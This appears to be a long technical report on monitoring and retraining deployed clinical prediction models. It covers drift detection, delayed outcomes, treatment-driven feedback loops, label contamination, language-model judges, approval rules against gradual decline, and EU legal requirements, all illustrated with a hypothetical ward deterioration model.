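A two-sample test calculates a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Badea and colleagues measured the difference between 200 reference images and 200 recent ones. They then pooled all 400 and, 999 times, split them at random into two sets of 200 and measured the difference again. If four of the shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 999), or 0.005. The calculation assumes independent cases, so a patient who stays on the ward for three weeks should count as one case.

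In large samples, these tests pick up trivial changes. If the share of patients over 75 rises from 20% to 23% among 1,000 patients, the rise is 2.4 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5% level, yet the stability index is only 0.005. In small samples, the tests can miss large changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 X-rays never gave a significant result, and samples of 4,000 gave one only after a 40% increase. A small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

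### Checking every week

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If the hospital tests 50 inputs every week, it can expect 2.5 false alerts a week, or 130 a year. If the inputs were independent, 92% of weeks would bring at least one. A stricter limit of 0.1% per test would reduce the rate to one false alert every 20 weeks on average, but real changes would then have to be larger or last longer to trigger an alert.

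Testing even a single stable measurement every week at the 5% significance level gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that the standard tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, which continuous monitoring never has.

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, removes the need to choose the two periods by hand. The software keeps a window of recent results, such as 1 for each deterioration the ward model caught and 0 for each it missed. After each new result it tries every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a limit, it drops the older part and reports a change. In the simplest version, for parts of n₀ and n₁ results and *n* in total, the limit is

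√[ ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4*n*/δ) ]

where δ is the accepted chance of a false cut at each step. This caution is expensive on a small ward. After 40 stable weeks at 80% sensitivity, with δ at 5%, a drop to 70% would typically take about 18 weeks to cross the limit. Later versions use somewhat tighter limits. And because δ applies to each step, false cuts still accumulate over a long run.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is designed to detect small changes that persist. Its user first specifies the change to look for, such as a doubling of the odds of an alert. The ward model normally raises an alert for 12% of patients, and doubling the odds would raise that to 21%. Each alert then adds 0.58 to a running total, and each patient without an alert subtracts 0.11. These amounts come from the logarithm of each result's probability at the 21% rate divided by its probability at the 12% rate. The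 total never goes below zero. It keeps falling back at the normal rate, but at the higher rate it climbs until it crosses a limit.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used charts of this type on two commercial chest X-ray tools, replaying stored images from two NHS trusts. They adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex, and ran 5,000 simulations per finding to set a limit that a stable tool would cross about 5% of the time. The charts signalled few changes, but they cover only one trust, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days and the researchers tried to collect the other trust's data too late. Any hospital that expects to investigate an alarm should check how long its own system keeps this data.

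Some newer tests control false alarms over the whole life of a system. *When Your Model Stops Working* proves that if the model stays calibrated, the chance that its monitor ever raises an alarm stays below a chosen figure. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applies the same idea to a model's error rate. Its tests keep a running range of plausible values for that rate and raise a warning only when the data show a significant increase, so a change in the patients that doesn't affect accuracy should not cause an alarm. These tests come closest to what a hospital wants, but they need the correct answers to measure errors.

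### Waiting for outcomes

Confirmed cases accumulate slowly on the ward because few patients deteriorate. Suppose sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. With 50 deteriorating patients a week, the standard error of the weekly figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the fall is 1.8 standard errors after one week. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96 standard errors, so it would miss the fall more often than not. After four weeks and 200 cases, the fall is 3.5 standard errors and the test would very likely detect it, but by then the model has missed 20 patients it would have caught before.

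Recording adds further delay. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) lists typical delays for four systems in clinical use: one to three days for deterioration on a ward, up to two weeks for sepsis, up to 30 days for a risk score from scans, and two to eight weeks for an outpatient diagnosis. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector that had to wait a month for outcomes never raised an alarm. But the simulation lasted only about 33 days, so hardly any outcomes had arrived by the end, and the result mostly reflects the delay.

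Hospitals therefore look for earlier signals. Kopanitsa followed the four systems for 18 to 24 months while nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One of the systems predicts deterioration among inpatients, much like the invented ward model.

| Inpatient deterioration model | Before release | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

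A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the model's high risk estimates tend to be too high and its low ones too low. Within six months, the slope had clearly fallen, while AUROC had hardly changed. Depending on which system Kopanitsa left out of the analysis, missing and late inputs accounted for 21 to 28% of the variation in performance across the systems. Changes in the patient population accounted for 5 to 7%. These correlations come from a single organisation, but they are useful because software can count missing laboratory values as soon as the model runs. The imaging system was an exception. Its AUROC fell the furthest of the four, from 0.86 to 0.79, so calibration isn't always the more sensitive measure.

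The model's own scores are another early signal. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the distribution of a model's outputs had moved, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The test detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, but not a switch by two other hospitals to a more sensitive version of a third blood test. It detected no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020. Subasri and colleagues also used alarms to trigger retraining, and report an AUROC 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's during the pandemic. That figure may well be a mistake, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the unchanged model would therefore have scored 0.56 at most, barely better than guessing.

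Software can also estimate performance before any outcomes arrive, by adding up the patients' risk scores. Suppose the ward's 120 patients with alerts have an average score of 33.3%, and the other 880 an average of 1.14%. If the model is calibrated, about 40 patients in the first group and 10 in the second should deteriorate, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 40 in 50, or 80%. Now suppose ten more patients deteriorate without an alert because the new drug hides their warning signs. The scores and the estimate stay the same, but the model actually catches 40 of 60, or 67%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that when the relation between inputs and outcome changes, a model can still assign high confidence to predictions that are now wrong. It adds that the estimates can remain reliable if the change is gradual and smooth. Either way, someone has to check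 calibration against real outcomes from time to time.

### When treatment changes the record

Treating patients after an alert distorts monitoring as well as retraining, even when outcomes arrive on time. Suppose that if staff ignored the alerts, 50 patients would deteriorate each week and the model would correctly predict 40 of those cases, a sensitivity of 80%. If staff act on the alerts and prevent 20 of those 40 deteriorations, the records will show 20 patients who deteriorated after an alert and 10 who deteriorated without one. Recorded sensitivity falls to 67% (20 of 30) and recorded precision halves to 17%, even though the model has not changed.

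Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Kopanitsa's deterioration model counts a transfer to intensive care as the outcome, and the ward team sees the model's list of high-risk patients. If a high score prompts a transfer that the patient did not need, the score will still count as correct.

The first remedy is to state exactly what the model should predict. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics more often and sooner. Nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without the antibiotics, so one option is to evaluate the model only on patients who received standard care.

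Weighting can then correct the estimate. Suppose the ward's staff respond to a random half of the 120 alerts and always prevent deterioration. Among the other 60 patients, 20 deteriorate and 40 do not. If each of the 60 counts twice, the totals return to 40 and 80, and sensitivity is 80% again. In practice, staff respond to the patients who look worst, so the analyst has to use the records to estimate each patient's chance of going untreated. The method fails for any group that staff always treat, which will often be the patients at highest risk. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that, once predictions influence care, choosing what to monitor is a causal question, and that choice determines whether ordinary records are enough or someone has to run an experiment.

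### What an investigator adds

Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from lending of an alarm that software cannot explain. A model treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone, so every customer looks riskier although nobody's finances have changed. No stability index can distinguish this from a real change in the customers, but an investigator who has heard about the new lender can.

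An investigator might start by comparing the date the figure changed with the dates when the hospital introduced new equipment or forms or moved departments. If the share of patients over 75 jumped overnight, a fault in the date-of-birth field is more likely than a real influx of older patients. Reading 20 sets of patient notes may show which it was. The doctor who labels treated patients has a harder task, and seeing the model's score may bias the labels.

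Some ground truth exists only because people create it. If software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, nobody finds the ones it wrongly cleared. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software cleared. Random selection is important because the error rate in a sample of complaints or suspicious cases can't be applied to the rest.

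The investigator also decides how urgent an alarm is. Badea and colleagues suggest that an alarm about a model's internal numbers should lead to a check of the equipment and the data feed, while evidence of harm may justify recalibration or a rollback. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and suspending the tool when safety is at risk. There is little official guidance on where to set these thresholds. The US regulator asked the public what should trigger a further assessment and how expert reviewers should take part (Yoo and Bailey, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The consultation closed on 1 December 2025.

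### Checks on subgroups

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose ten of the ward's 50 deteriorating patients have kidney disease, and the model's sensitivity for them falls from 80% to 50%, so it catches five of the ten instead of eight. Overall sensitivity falls only to 74%, a drop of about one standard error for a week's data, which is too small to notice. Among the kidney patients, the drop is about 2.4 standard errors, so a separate check on them has a fair chance of detecting it in the first week.

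The hospital would have to know which group to check. If it checks 20 groups a week at the 5% level, it can expect one false alarm a week. Small groups also take time to assess, since a group with two deteriorations a week needs five weeks to reach ten cases. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* adds that the characteristics that define an affected group are often unmeasured or unidentified. For example, a tool tested on many kinds of scanner may be used mostly in clinics with poor scanners, and the record may have no field that shows this.

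Model performance does fall for some subgroups of patients. Subasri and colleagues found that AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the changes in blood test ordering in Toronto. It fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after one of the two changes.

Software can also monitor the gap between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) ran a CUSUM, a monitor based on a running total, on 21 combinations of model and dataset already adjusted for fairness, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap. The monitor flagged nine almost at once, because the adjustment had never brought them under the limit. It flagged five more seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and never flagged the other seven. The lack of an alarm doesn't show that the gap stayed under the limit, since one of those seven started with a gap of 0.010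 and peaked near 0.13, but too briefly for the running total to build up.

Subgroup checks need data on who belongs to which group. Health data and data revealing ethnic origin are among the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, which an organisation may process only under a listed exception. Age and sex are not special categories. One exception covers the management of healthcare, and another covers the quality and safety of medical devices, where EU or national law provides for it. A hospital will normally have a basis for using diagnoses it already holds, but it needs a more careful argument to collect ethnic origin only for monitoring.

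Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exceptionally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, was not enough. Providers had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The permission did not cover deployers, so the hospital could not rely on it. It also referred to bias checks on training, validation and test data, so whether it covers monitoring after release is debatable. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus sought to extend the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so anyone who relies on it needs the amended text rather than the 2024 version.

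### Language models as monitors

A system that writes text is harder to monitor, because often no later event shows whether an answer was right. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI in health. Developers increasingly use a second language model to judge the first one's answers.

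In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) released GOVLLM, open-source software that uses judge models to check legal compliance. An operator chooses criteria such as transparency, privacy and human oversight, and gives each a weight and a minimum score. The judge models score each answer, and the software combines the scores into a weighted total. A new model goes through a test stage and then needs a person's approval before use. If its scores later fall below the threshold, the software suspends it until someone has investigated. If the judges disagree by more than a set amount, the software refers the answer to a person.

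Dussert tested four small judge models, of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on 49 prepared cases with four yes-or-no questions each. With the questions in their original order, the models agreed with the prepared answers 51.5% to 71.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Changing the order cut the best judge's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. The weakest judge's reasons matched its scores most often, 92.7% of the time, so a reviewer who read its explanations would have found them coherent but often wrong.

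A panel with a different judge for each criterion reached 72.6%, against 69.1% for the best single judge across all question orders. Dussert chose the panel members by their results on the same 49 cases, which favours the panel, and puts the uncertainty for a single criterion at up to 30 percentage points either way. The referral rule depends on disagreement between judges, but in live use each judge scores only its own criterion, so there is no second score to compare. Dussert has not yet tested the drift detection on live data. Larger judges may well do better, but Dussert used only small ones so that all the data could stay on the operator's own machines, which a hospital might also want.

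Errors at this level make a real change hard to detect. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time about both good and bad answers, and the true share of bad answers rises from 2% to 5%. The judge flags 30.8% of answers before the rise and 32.0% after it. The operator would need roughly 6,000 judged answers to detect that difference at two standard errors, and the flagged share would be far above the true rate both times. To correct for this, people have to label a random sample of answers and measure how often the judge is wrong, then do so again whenever the judge model changes.

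## Retraining: from a trigger to a released version

When monitoring shows that a model has a problem, retraining is one of several possible responses, and usually one of the more expensive. Some systems also retrain when monitoring has found nothing wrong, because their trigger (the rule that starts retraining) is a date.

### What starts a retraining

Scheduled retraining happens at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. It can correct slow drift that nobody has noticed, and staff can plan the labelling and review around it. Beyond a certain point, shortening the interval improves accuracy very little. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average daily error in the bed count was 2.57 with weekly retraining and 2.73 with monthly, which was not significantly worse. A hospital that wants a person to read every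 test report can therefore retrain monthly, with 12 release decisions a year instead of 52, and lose very little accuracy.

Drift-triggered retraining starts when the model's inputs or scores move past a limit. It is quick because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but it responds to some harmless changes and misses some harmful ones. On the ward, a limit of 0.1 on the population stability index would trigger retraining after the rise in patients over 75, which may not have worsened the model's performance. The new drug that hides warning signs would probably not trigger retraining.

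Performance-triggered retraining starts when a measured result such as sensitivity falls. It responds to the problem the hospital cares about, but it responds late. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about four weeks to show clearly. If the team then wants records from 500 deteriorating patients after the change, it needs ten weeks of data, including those four, and the model misses five extra patients a week throughout. Many teams would do well to combine scheduled retraining with a performance trigger.

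A model can also keep learning during use, adjusting its parameters after every patient or small batch. The release gate then has no candidate version to test before a change reaches patients. A developer can test snapshots, but only once the nurses are already using them. Retraining differs because it produces a fixed version that a person or a program can accept or refuse before it is used. Even a system that refits its model every night is retraining if it tests each new version before switching to it.

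### Cheaper answers

An investigator who knows the cause of a problem can often solve it without a new model.

| Cause on the ward | Cheapest adequate answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The new analyser reads low | Repair the feed by correcting the values | The model's inputs |
| Patients deteriorate half as often but show the same signs | Recalibrate | The scores, but not the order of patients |
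| Nurses can't keep up with 120 alerts a week | Raise the threshold | The number of alerts and of missed patients |
| The model fails only for patients with kidney disease | Restrict use | Who gets a score |
| An epidemic brings in patients unlike any in the records | Withdraw the model for now | Nurses go back to conventional scoring |
| A new drug hides the warning signs | Retrain, perhaps with the drug as a new input | The formula itself |

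Recalibration usually fits only a slope and an intercept, so it needs far less data than retraining, but it cannot fix a model that ranks patients in the wrong order. Moving a threshold needs no training, but it always trades missed patients against false alarms. If the hospital lowers the threshold to catch 45 deteriorating patients a week instead of 40, and alerts rise from 120 to 200, staff get 75 more false alarms a week, or 15 for each extra patient caught.

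Health Imaging's *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance* describes researchers who built an entirely new model and found the extra labour worthwhile. They still advised trying the options methodically, since recalibrating or refitting the existing model may be enough in other cases. A model may also be withdrawn, as happened to a sepsis model after COVID-19 changed the patients it was scoring (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*).

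Diagnosis has to come first because retraining can hide a fault without removing it. If software refits the ward model to the low readings from the new analyser, sensitivity may recover and the investigation may end there. When the laboratory later adjusts the analyser, the model will be wrong in the opposite direction.

Sometimes the problem is in the labels. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration had shifted in models for delirium and sepsis. Both models took their labels from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, while a third model, for acute kidney injury, used a fixed rule based on laboratory values. The researchers suspected that coding practice explained the difference, though they did not analyse the cause thoroughly. If they were right, the patients may hardly have changed, and a retrained model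 would mostly have learned the new coding practice.

### From data to release

If retraining is the right answer, the candidate version passes through nine steps. Software can do part of each one.

| Step | What software can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting data | Reject impossible or incomplete records | Which past months still resemble the ward today |
| Labelling | Apply a fixed rule, such as transfer to intensive care | Whether a treated patient would have deteriorated |
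| Protecting the test set | Keep each patient out of either training or testing | Whether the test patients represent future ones |
| Comparing with the version in use | Calculate the difference and its uncertainty | Which new errors are acceptable in return for which gains |
| Testing subgroups | Test every group on a list | Which groups belong on the list |
| Shadow deployment | Count alerts, crashes and missing inputs | Why the two versions disagree about a patient |
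| Limited release | Stop the candidate at a preset limit | Where to start, and whether nurses can work with it |
| Full release | Install the version and log its number | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Rollback | Restore the old version at a preset limit | Where to set the limit, and which patients need a second look |

Software can also test the system around the model. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, describe checks on data quality, individual components and how those components work together. They recommend storing versions of both the data and the model so that someone can reproduce the result later. If a candidate fails one of these checks, no human needs to decide whether to release it.

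The test set needs protection because using it to choose among candidates makes it less reliable. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates, all with a true sensitivity of 80%, and tests each on the same 500 deteriorating patients. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so if the candidates' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 83% by luck. Real candidates make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller, but the winner's score is still biased upward. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, avoid the problem by testing a candidate only on newly collected monitoring data.

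The comparison with the version in use should follow individual patients, because two totals can hide a good deal. Here are results for 500 deteriorating patients:

| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version catches | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Current version misses | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

Sensitivity rises from 80% with the current version to 84% with the candidate. The versions disagree about 70 patients, so the standard error of the net gain of 20 patients is about √70, or 8.4, and the gain is unlikely to be chance. But the candidate misses 25 patients whom the current version catches. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises teams for relying on aggregate scores alone, because an update that improves the overall score can introduce new errors that affect users. A doctor should read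 the notes of those 25 patients. If most of them had the same illness, the candidate may need more work despite its higher sensitivity.

Showing that a candidate is not worse takes longer than most release schedules allow. Suppose the two versions are equally good and disagree about 14% of deteriorating patients, as in the table. Suppose also that the team accepts a 5% risk of passing a version that is worse by exactly the loss it wants to rule out, and wants an 80% chance of passing an equal one. Ruling out a loss of five percentage points then takes about 350 deteriorating patients, or seven weeks of data. Ruling out a two-point loss takes nearly 2,200 patients, or 43 weeks. Only ten of the 50 weekly deteriorations involve kidney disease, so ruling out even a five-point loss in that group takes 35 weeks. The approver will often have to decide before the evidence on small groups is complete.

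In shadow deployment, the candidate runs on live patients but nobody sees its output. This is a good way to discover that an input arrives late or that the candidate would double the number of alerts. It is a flawed test of accuracy, because the current version still influences treatment. Suppose that, over two weeks, 100 patients would deteriorate if left untreated. Each version identifies 80 of them, including 70 that both identify. Staff act on the current version's alerts and prevent half of those 80 deteriorations. The records then show 60 deteriorations, of which the current version caught 40. The candidate would be expected to have caught 45, made up of 35 that both versions identified and ten that the current version missed. The candidate appears to catch 75% of deteriorations and the current version 67%, although the two are equally good. The difference arises because staff prevented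 some of the deteriorations that only the current version identified, but none of those that only the candidate identified. An analyst has to correct for this, for example by weighting as in the earlier section on monitoring.

A limited release puts the candidate in front of real users for the first time. If it covers a tenth of the patients, about 20 of them deteriorate in four weeks, so the standard error of the sensitivity is nine percentage points, which is far too large to confirm the earlier tests. The hospital learns more about how many alerts nurses receive, how they respond and whether they understand what has changed.

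To be able to roll back, the provider has to keep the old version, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. The old version may no longer work if the laboratory has since changed its units, so someone should test the rollback before releasing the new version. Rolling back also restores the old version's faults, which are presumably why the team replaced it. Software can switch versions within minutes, but a person has to find the patients whom the faulty new version missed.

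### Training on outcomes that alerts have changed

When treatment prevents half of the deteriorations that the ward model correctly predicts, the model's recorded precision falls from one in three to one in six. A new version fitted only to these records will assign similar patients half the risk that the old version did. If the alert threshold is 20% and treatment halves every patient's risk, patients whom the old version scored between 20% and 40% no longer trigger an alert. Staff then stop treating them early, more of them deteriorate, and the next retraining raises their scores again.

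Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, trace the bias to an extra causal path from the old score through the treatment to the outcome. The new version is trained on outcomes from patients whose care the old version guided. Once the new version is released, the old scores no longer guide care, so the new version's estimates are wrong from the first day.

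Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect with data from 130,000 intensive care patients. For one experiment, they divided hospital records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and applied it to the next. They changed the recorded outcome of a share of the correctly predicted deaths to survival, as if treatment had worked, and then retrained. They reset the threshold each time to aim for a sensitivity of 90%, so a worse model mainly had lower specificity, the share of patients without the outcome who get no alert. (The ward model's specificity is 870 of 950, or 92%.)

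When treatment prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk. Performance levelled off after one or two rounds of retraining. In the final paper, published in October 2023, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

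That loss is surprisingly large for so small a change in the data. Part of it may come from another feature of the simulation, which changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to be safe, to represent patients whom staff had neglected. If one patient in ten dies, that adds about four false deaths per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the four or five deaths that treatment removes. The loss also did not grow in proportion to the share of deaths prevented. Average specificity across all rounds was 0.60 with no effect on care, 0.48 when treatment prevented 5% of the predicted deaths and 0.41 when it prevented 50%.

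A hospital's models can also damage each other's data. In a second experiment, a model for acute kidney injury was in use while records accumulated for a later model that predicts death. Of 1,074 deaths, 404 followed a kidney injury. When treatment prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, the records contained 185 fewer deaths. The later model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, but its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. The later model's provider could not detect this from its own logs. One of the researchers, quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, recommends that health systems track every patient affected by a model's predictions.

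Evidence from a real ward suggests that retraining does less harm than the intensive care simulation indicated. CHARTwatch has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) examined 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. They then simulated retraining with a range of values for how often an alert prevents the outcome, and 10% came closest to the real system. Each retraining reduced the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. This study is a better guide for tools like CHARTwatch than the intensive care simulation because observations of staff behaviour informed its assumptions. It suggests that retraining once is fairly safe, but that retraining monthly could do serious harm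 within a year.

The remedies are imperfect. Colacci and colleagues found that removing alerted patients who did not deteriorate may help, since treatment may have prevented their deterioration. On the ward, this would remove 100 of the 120 alerted patients, leaving only the 20 who deteriorated. The next version could then predict that such patients always deteriorate, and AUROC would not necessarily reveal the error. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding every patient whose care a prediction had changed, and separately tried adding an input that recorded the change. Neither fully restored specificity. Records from before the first release don't have this problem, but they become more outdated every year.

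### Labels that repeat the model's errors

False alerts can also contaminate the data. Suppose the doctor who labels the ward's records can see the alerts and, influenced by them, wrongly decides that eight of the 80 patients with false alerts would have deteriorated without treatment. If the other labels are right, the records contain 58 deteriorations, of which the model caught 48. Its measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 83% and its precision from 33% to 40%, although the model has not improved. The next version will then be trained on the eight wrong labels as if they were correct.

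Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied an extreme form of this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the false prediction comes true. The researchers used data from 31,269 intensive care stays with a mortality of about 10%, and recorded every false prediction of death as an actual death before each model update.

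In one test, a model initially raised false alarms for 20% of survivors. This rate kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUROC stayed stable because the model's ranking of patients hardly changed. In another test, a model trained on two early years and never updated did worse than one updated yearly with correct labels, but better than one updated yearly with contaminated labels. Among the update methods, small updates on the newest batch alone raised false alarms fastest. Refitting on the past year alone was nearly as bad, although earlier research on clean data had recommended it. Refitting on all the data, including the original records, was among the safest methods.

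Adam and colleagues call this a worst case because it assumes that doctors always follow the model. When simulated doctors relied on their own judgement part of the time, false alarms rose more slowly. The follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), found that halving the number of errors that reached the records helped more when simulated people corrected errors at random than when a stricter threshold removed them. The threshold removes only borderline cases, while people also catch some of the model's confident mistakes.

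The 2022 paper also tested software for finding the contaminated labels. On credit data, none of the three methods did better than chance. On the hospital data, the crude approach of dropping every patient for whom the model had predicted death worked best. Simpler models held up better than complex ones when the false alarm rate was high, because they are less able to memorise wrong labels. Frequent updates did harm if the developer discarded old records but made little difference if the developer kept them.

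None of this shows up in shadow deployment, because a hidden prediction can't influence a doctor. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion on a random selection of patients before they see the prediction, and again just afterwards. The difference measures the model's influence, and the team can leave unreliable cases out of the next training set. An even simpler precaution for the ward's labeller is to hide the scores and alerts while the doctor reads the notes. This doesn't remove all influence, because the notes may mention that a nurse responded to an alert.

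### What Article 15(4) requires

Article 15(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

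This describes the labeller's problem well, because the model's false alerts influence the labels, which are input for the next version. It fits the other loop less well, because an alert that saves a patient is a correct, unbiased output that still corrupts the next training set. A provider would have only a weak argument in practice that Article 15(4) leaves this case out, since the retrained version will have biased outputs, and the same paragraph requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people.

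It is also debatable whether a model that the provider retrains monthly and releases in fixed versions "continues to learn". The phrase most obviously means learning during use. But the models that Vaid and colleagues simulated changed only between periods, and a single retraining damaged them. Reading the paragraph to exclude periodic retraining would leave out the systems in which researchers have demonstrated the problem.

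The paragraph does not require any particular measure. Reasonable measures for the ward would be a log of which patients had an alert and how staff responded, labels from doctors who have not seen the scores, and a permanent store of records from before the first release. If the provider retrains without any of these, it will struggle to show that it has reduced the risk as far as possible.

### Decline through a series of acceptable updates

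Even with perfect labels, a series of updates that each meet the release rule can make a model steadily worse. Suppose the ward's rule accepts a candidate if its sensitivity is at most two points below that of the version in use. Five updates at that limit lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The model now misses 15 patients a week instead of ten, even though every approver followed the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug only has to be about as good as the previous one.

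A small loss is allowed because a slightly less sensitive version may raise far fewer false alarms, and because a test can never prove that two versions are exactly equal. Feng and colleagues therefore call an update acceptable if no measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. They simulated several approval rules with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each update is acceptable by their definition, but after two of them both measures are 1.25 points lower.

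| Approval rule | Updates approved, on average | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% |
| Compare with the version in use | 8.9 | 71.5% |
| Compare with the original version | 1.2 | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 1.0 | 77.8% |

Comparing candidates only with the original model fails when the model first improves. In another simulation, the original had a sensitivity of 69.7%, and the proposed versions improved for a while before alternating between decline and recovery. The rule that used the original as its reference approved 42 updates and ended at 74.9%, because even a poor version could outperform the weak original. The rule that compared each candidate with every approved version ended at 79.9%. It prevents bio-creep because the best version ever approved remains one of the references. With a two-point margin on the ward, once an approved version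 has reached 84%, no version known to be below 82% can be approved.

That rule also limits the number of mistakes from repeated testing. Each test uses part of an error budget, and the rule restores that part once the test is old enough. A less strict variant also adds to the budget whenever a test shows that a version is better than the previous benchmark.

The strict rule and its generous variant both slow improvement. When each proposed version was four points better than the last on both measures, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the period under the strict rule and 75.7% under the generous variant. Comparing only with the version in use gave 77.1%, and approving everything gave 79.0%. All four rules eventually reached about 80%. (The paper's text reports a final gap of four points between two of the rules, but its results table does not show this gap.) For a medical device, a delay of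 this size seems acceptable if it avoids a seven-point decline. The delay would be longer on a small ward, since a two-point margin already takes 43 weeks to test.

Providers can inadvertently cause bio-creep by lowering the documented sensitivity after an update. Under Paul and Nandy's rule for pass marks, the ward's first update must reach a sensitivity of 77%, three points below the documented 80%. If the provider then changes the documented figure to 77%, the next update only has to reach the fixed minimum of 75%. The model can therefore lose five points before the minimum stops the decline, although the rule seemed to allow only three.

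Feng and colleagues proved their guarantees for a patient population that stays the same, though the guarantees still hold under some change if the ranking of the versions remains stable. When the ranking kept changing, the strict rule approved versions that were only temporarily better, and sensitivity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. This limitation is serious for retraining, since drift is usually the reason for an update. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for rules that control errors while the data change.

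Feng and colleagues also concede that no automatic rule can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. On the ward, the experts could run the original version, the best later version and the current one on the same recent patients, and compare the results with labels from doctors who had not seen the scores. They could also retire an old reference version if the ward has changed so much that beating it is no longer a useful test.

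## Who is responsible for what

Suppose software retrains the ward model overnight, and an approver at the provider signs the release the next morning. A week later, a patient with kidney disease deteriorates and the new version raises no alert, although the old one would have. The question "Who was responsible?" could mean four different things here.

- Performing a task means doing the work. Software fitted the new version and ran the tests.
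- Deciding means choosing between options. The approver could have refused the version.
- Being accountable means having to explain the result inside the organisation and put it right. At the provider, this is a senior manager who may never have seen the test report.
- Being liable means that a court or public authority can impose damages, a fine or another penalty, usually on the company or the hospital.

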